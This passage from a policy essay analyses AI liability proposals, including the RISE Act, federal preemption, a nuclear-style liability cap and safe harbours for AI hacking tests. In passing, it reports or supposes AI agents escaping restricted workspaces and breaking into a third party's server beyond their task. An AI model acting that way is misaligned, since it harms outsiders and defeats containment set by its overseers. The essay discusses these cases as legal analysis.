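Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act to cover cases in which a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional relies on AI while serving a client. The professional would remain responsible for checking the AI's work. The developer would be immune if it had published a "model card" describing the model's training, testing and limits, and a "model specification" containing the instructions that govern its behaviour. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development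 & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

The bill would not protect a developer running its own hacking test, because no professional is using the model for a client. But it could affect outsiders once a model is on sale. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to find a client's missing invoices, and the agent breaks into a tile wholesaler's server to look for them. The developer's immunity isn't limited to claims by the client, so the wholesaler might have to sue the accountant instead of the developer. The developer would first have to show that a break-in counts as an "error", which the bill defines mainly as false or incomplete results and failures to perform a promised task.

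The developer has to publish the model's instructions, but the bill doesn't require the model to follow them. A developer whose model didn't follow its published instructions would therefore be immune unless the developer had been reckless or worse.

The rule on updates is more useful. A developer that discovers a serious new way its product can fail has 30 days to update its documents, and it loses its immunity if it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm. A developer that discovered on 8 May that its commercial agents were breaking out of restricted workspaces would have until 7 June to warn people. A similar rule for testing incidents would give developers a reason to disclose problems early.

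The bill would override state claims covered by the immunity, except claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It had no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have taken a public position on it.

### Are AI labs asking for a federal exemption?

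In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it, Tucker reported. In that remark, Bessent didn't distinguish between the labs, whose public positions differ.

OpenAI had supported an exemption in Illinois five months earlier, although only for catastrophes. Anthropic had opposed it. In Lehane's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), OpenAI had also asked Governor Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by following federal or international ones. Granting that request would not necessarily protect developers from victims' lawsuits.

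When OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend the Senate hearing on 30 September, the company said it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", according to Roll Call. It did not mention liability. Neither company is known to have publicly requested a general federal exemption, so Bessent's remark is partly right about OpenAI and seems unfair to Anthropic, though he may have known about private requests.

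### A federal duty of care, and the risk to state claims

Senators were discussing a different approach in mid-September. AI companies would have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were doing so. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) attributes these details to a Senate aide and a lobbyist.

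Courts normally enforce the existing duty of care under state negligence law only after someone is hurt. The commerce secretary could have asked OpenAI in June why it was letting the ExploitGym test continue. It is unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of the new duty. If Congress treated the secretary's approval as proof of reasonable care, the new duty would give developers a safe harbour.

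Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October, the same day as the draft CLAIM Act. Law360 describes Cantwell's framework as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" AI risks. If it uses thresholds like California's, it would not cover an ordinary break-in.

A federal law could also take away victims' claims without mentioning immunity. In 2008, the US Supreme Court decided the case of a patient whose heart catheter had burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding safety requirements for medical devices, and the court held that liability under state negligence law counted as such a requirement. The patient's claims failed because the catheter had gone through full federal approval.

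The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, raises this risk because it would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress used similarly broad wording and courts read it the same way, Hugging Face could lose a negligence claim against OpenAI. Congress could avoid this with one sentence preserving state claims for damages.

In return, the draft would at least require large developers to hire a federally licensed organisation twice a year to check their compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This resembles California's system of private verifiers, except that developers could not opt out.

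Congress has been slow to act. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The White House accord of 29 September

The commitment that AI executives signed at the White House sets out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should use, Roll Call reported. Trump fairly called it "morally binding", since it creates no penalty for companies that break it and gives no immunity to those that comply.

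A developer's safety promise could still matter in court. If the developer promised to audit its test environments and then didn't, a hacked company could use the promise as evidence of what the developer itself considered reasonable. A state could also argue that the promise misled the public, as California argues about OpenAI's earlier assurances. Vague promises would be less useful for either purpose.

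Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the hearing the next day that there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough.

### How the Price–Anderson Act limits nuclear liability

Congress has capped an industry's liability before. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability at $560 million per accident, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised the rest. Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share for large commercial reactors. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

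The money now comes in two layers, with a cap above them:

1. **Insurance.** The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of cover for each site.
2. **Pooled funds.** If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the pool can provide almost $16 billion.
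3. **The cap.** Owners owe nothing beyond those two layers, which together come to about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not guaranteed any.

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would pay about $100 million per reactor over five years. If the damage came to $40 billion, almost $24 billion would remain unpaid unless Congress acted.

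Victims also benefit, because owners must give up their main legal defences after a sufficiently serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. One federal court handles the claims. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid roughly $70 million in compensation and legal costs.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of an enormous accident, which is very hard to estimate. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 a year per reactor, while academic estimates from the 1990s ranged from about $2 million to $22 million. The damage above the cap could be large. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

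The AI industry has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five frontier developers had to fund a pool of the same size, each could owe about $3 billion for an accident at one of the others. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another's sandboxes. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. But a federal regulator also licenses every commercial reactor and can shut it down, and no American regulator licenses AI hacking tests. Without such a regulator, a cap on AI liability would give developers the kind of protection reactor owners have without the nuclear system's main safeguard.

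Liability for the known testing incidents would fall far below a billion-dollar cap. Hugging Face and the tile wholesaler would benefit from compulsory insurance and from the rule on legal defences, and Congress could adopt both without a cap.

### Would a safe harbour improve safety?

Developers can reasonably complain that there is no settled standard for careful testing. A safe harbour could set one in advance by protecting developers who seal the network, monitor the agents and stop the run if one gets out. But SB 3444 lets each developer write its own plan and the RISE Act mostly requires documents, so neither would specify how to run a hacking test.

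An official standard can provide much of this certainty without immunity. A developer that follows a good standard will usually win a negligence case, because the standard helps show what reasonable care requires. It might lose if the standard was poor, but victims most need the courts in such cases. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

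Supporters also expect safe harbours to encourage companies to invest in standards. Ohio has tried this with cybersecurity. Since 2018, a company that suffers a data breach has had a defence to some lawsuits if it followed a recognised security framework, such as the one from the federal standards agency NIST. The Ohio law is more demanding than SB 3444 because the company must comply with its written programme as well as adopt one, and because someone other than the company wrote the framework.

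Private certifiers are harder to trust because, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned, they might lower their standards to win clients. SB 813 now bars approved auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor next time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors. Audits also cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost OpenAI, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that supporting tougher rules might help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for its competitors.

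The argument that safe harbours encourage candour is less convincing. A developer with immunity has less to fear from publishing its mistakes, but if its immunity depends on following a safety plan, admitting that it broke the plan could cost it billions, which gives it more reason to stay quiet. Protection for disclosures deals with this problem more directly.

Immunity can also encourage developers to do only what the standard requires. Suppose the standard leaves out a monitor that costs $20,000 per test and prevents $100,000 of expected harm. The risk of negligence claims gives a developer a reason to buy the monitor, and immunity removes that reason. OpenAI's July test ran without the company's reasoning monitors, but it might still have met a standard that required only a sandbox and network controls.

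Lawmakers could respond by requiring "all reasonable precautions" as well as the listed ones. Courts would then have to decide which precautions were reasonable, so developers would get little more certainty than they have under negligence law.

The most serious objection is that outsiders would bear the losses. The wholesaler never chose to take part in the test, and immunity would prevent it from recovering its losses from the developer even if it could prove carelessness. Congress addressed a similar problem with vaccines in 1986. It gave manufacturers substantial protection from lawsuits, and people injured by vaccines can claim from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. A fee on high-risk AI tests could finance a similar fund, though the public benefit of an extra hacking test is much less certain than that of an extra vaccination.

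Connecticut has a more modest safe harbour. Since 2021, companies there that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework have generally not had to pay punitive damages after a data breach, but they still have to compensate victims. A law on AI testing could give the same protection to a developer that sealed its network, monitored the agents and told the victim promptly, though the developer would still owe the wholesaler its $200,000. The developer should have to prove that it did these things in the test that went wrong, since it holds the records.
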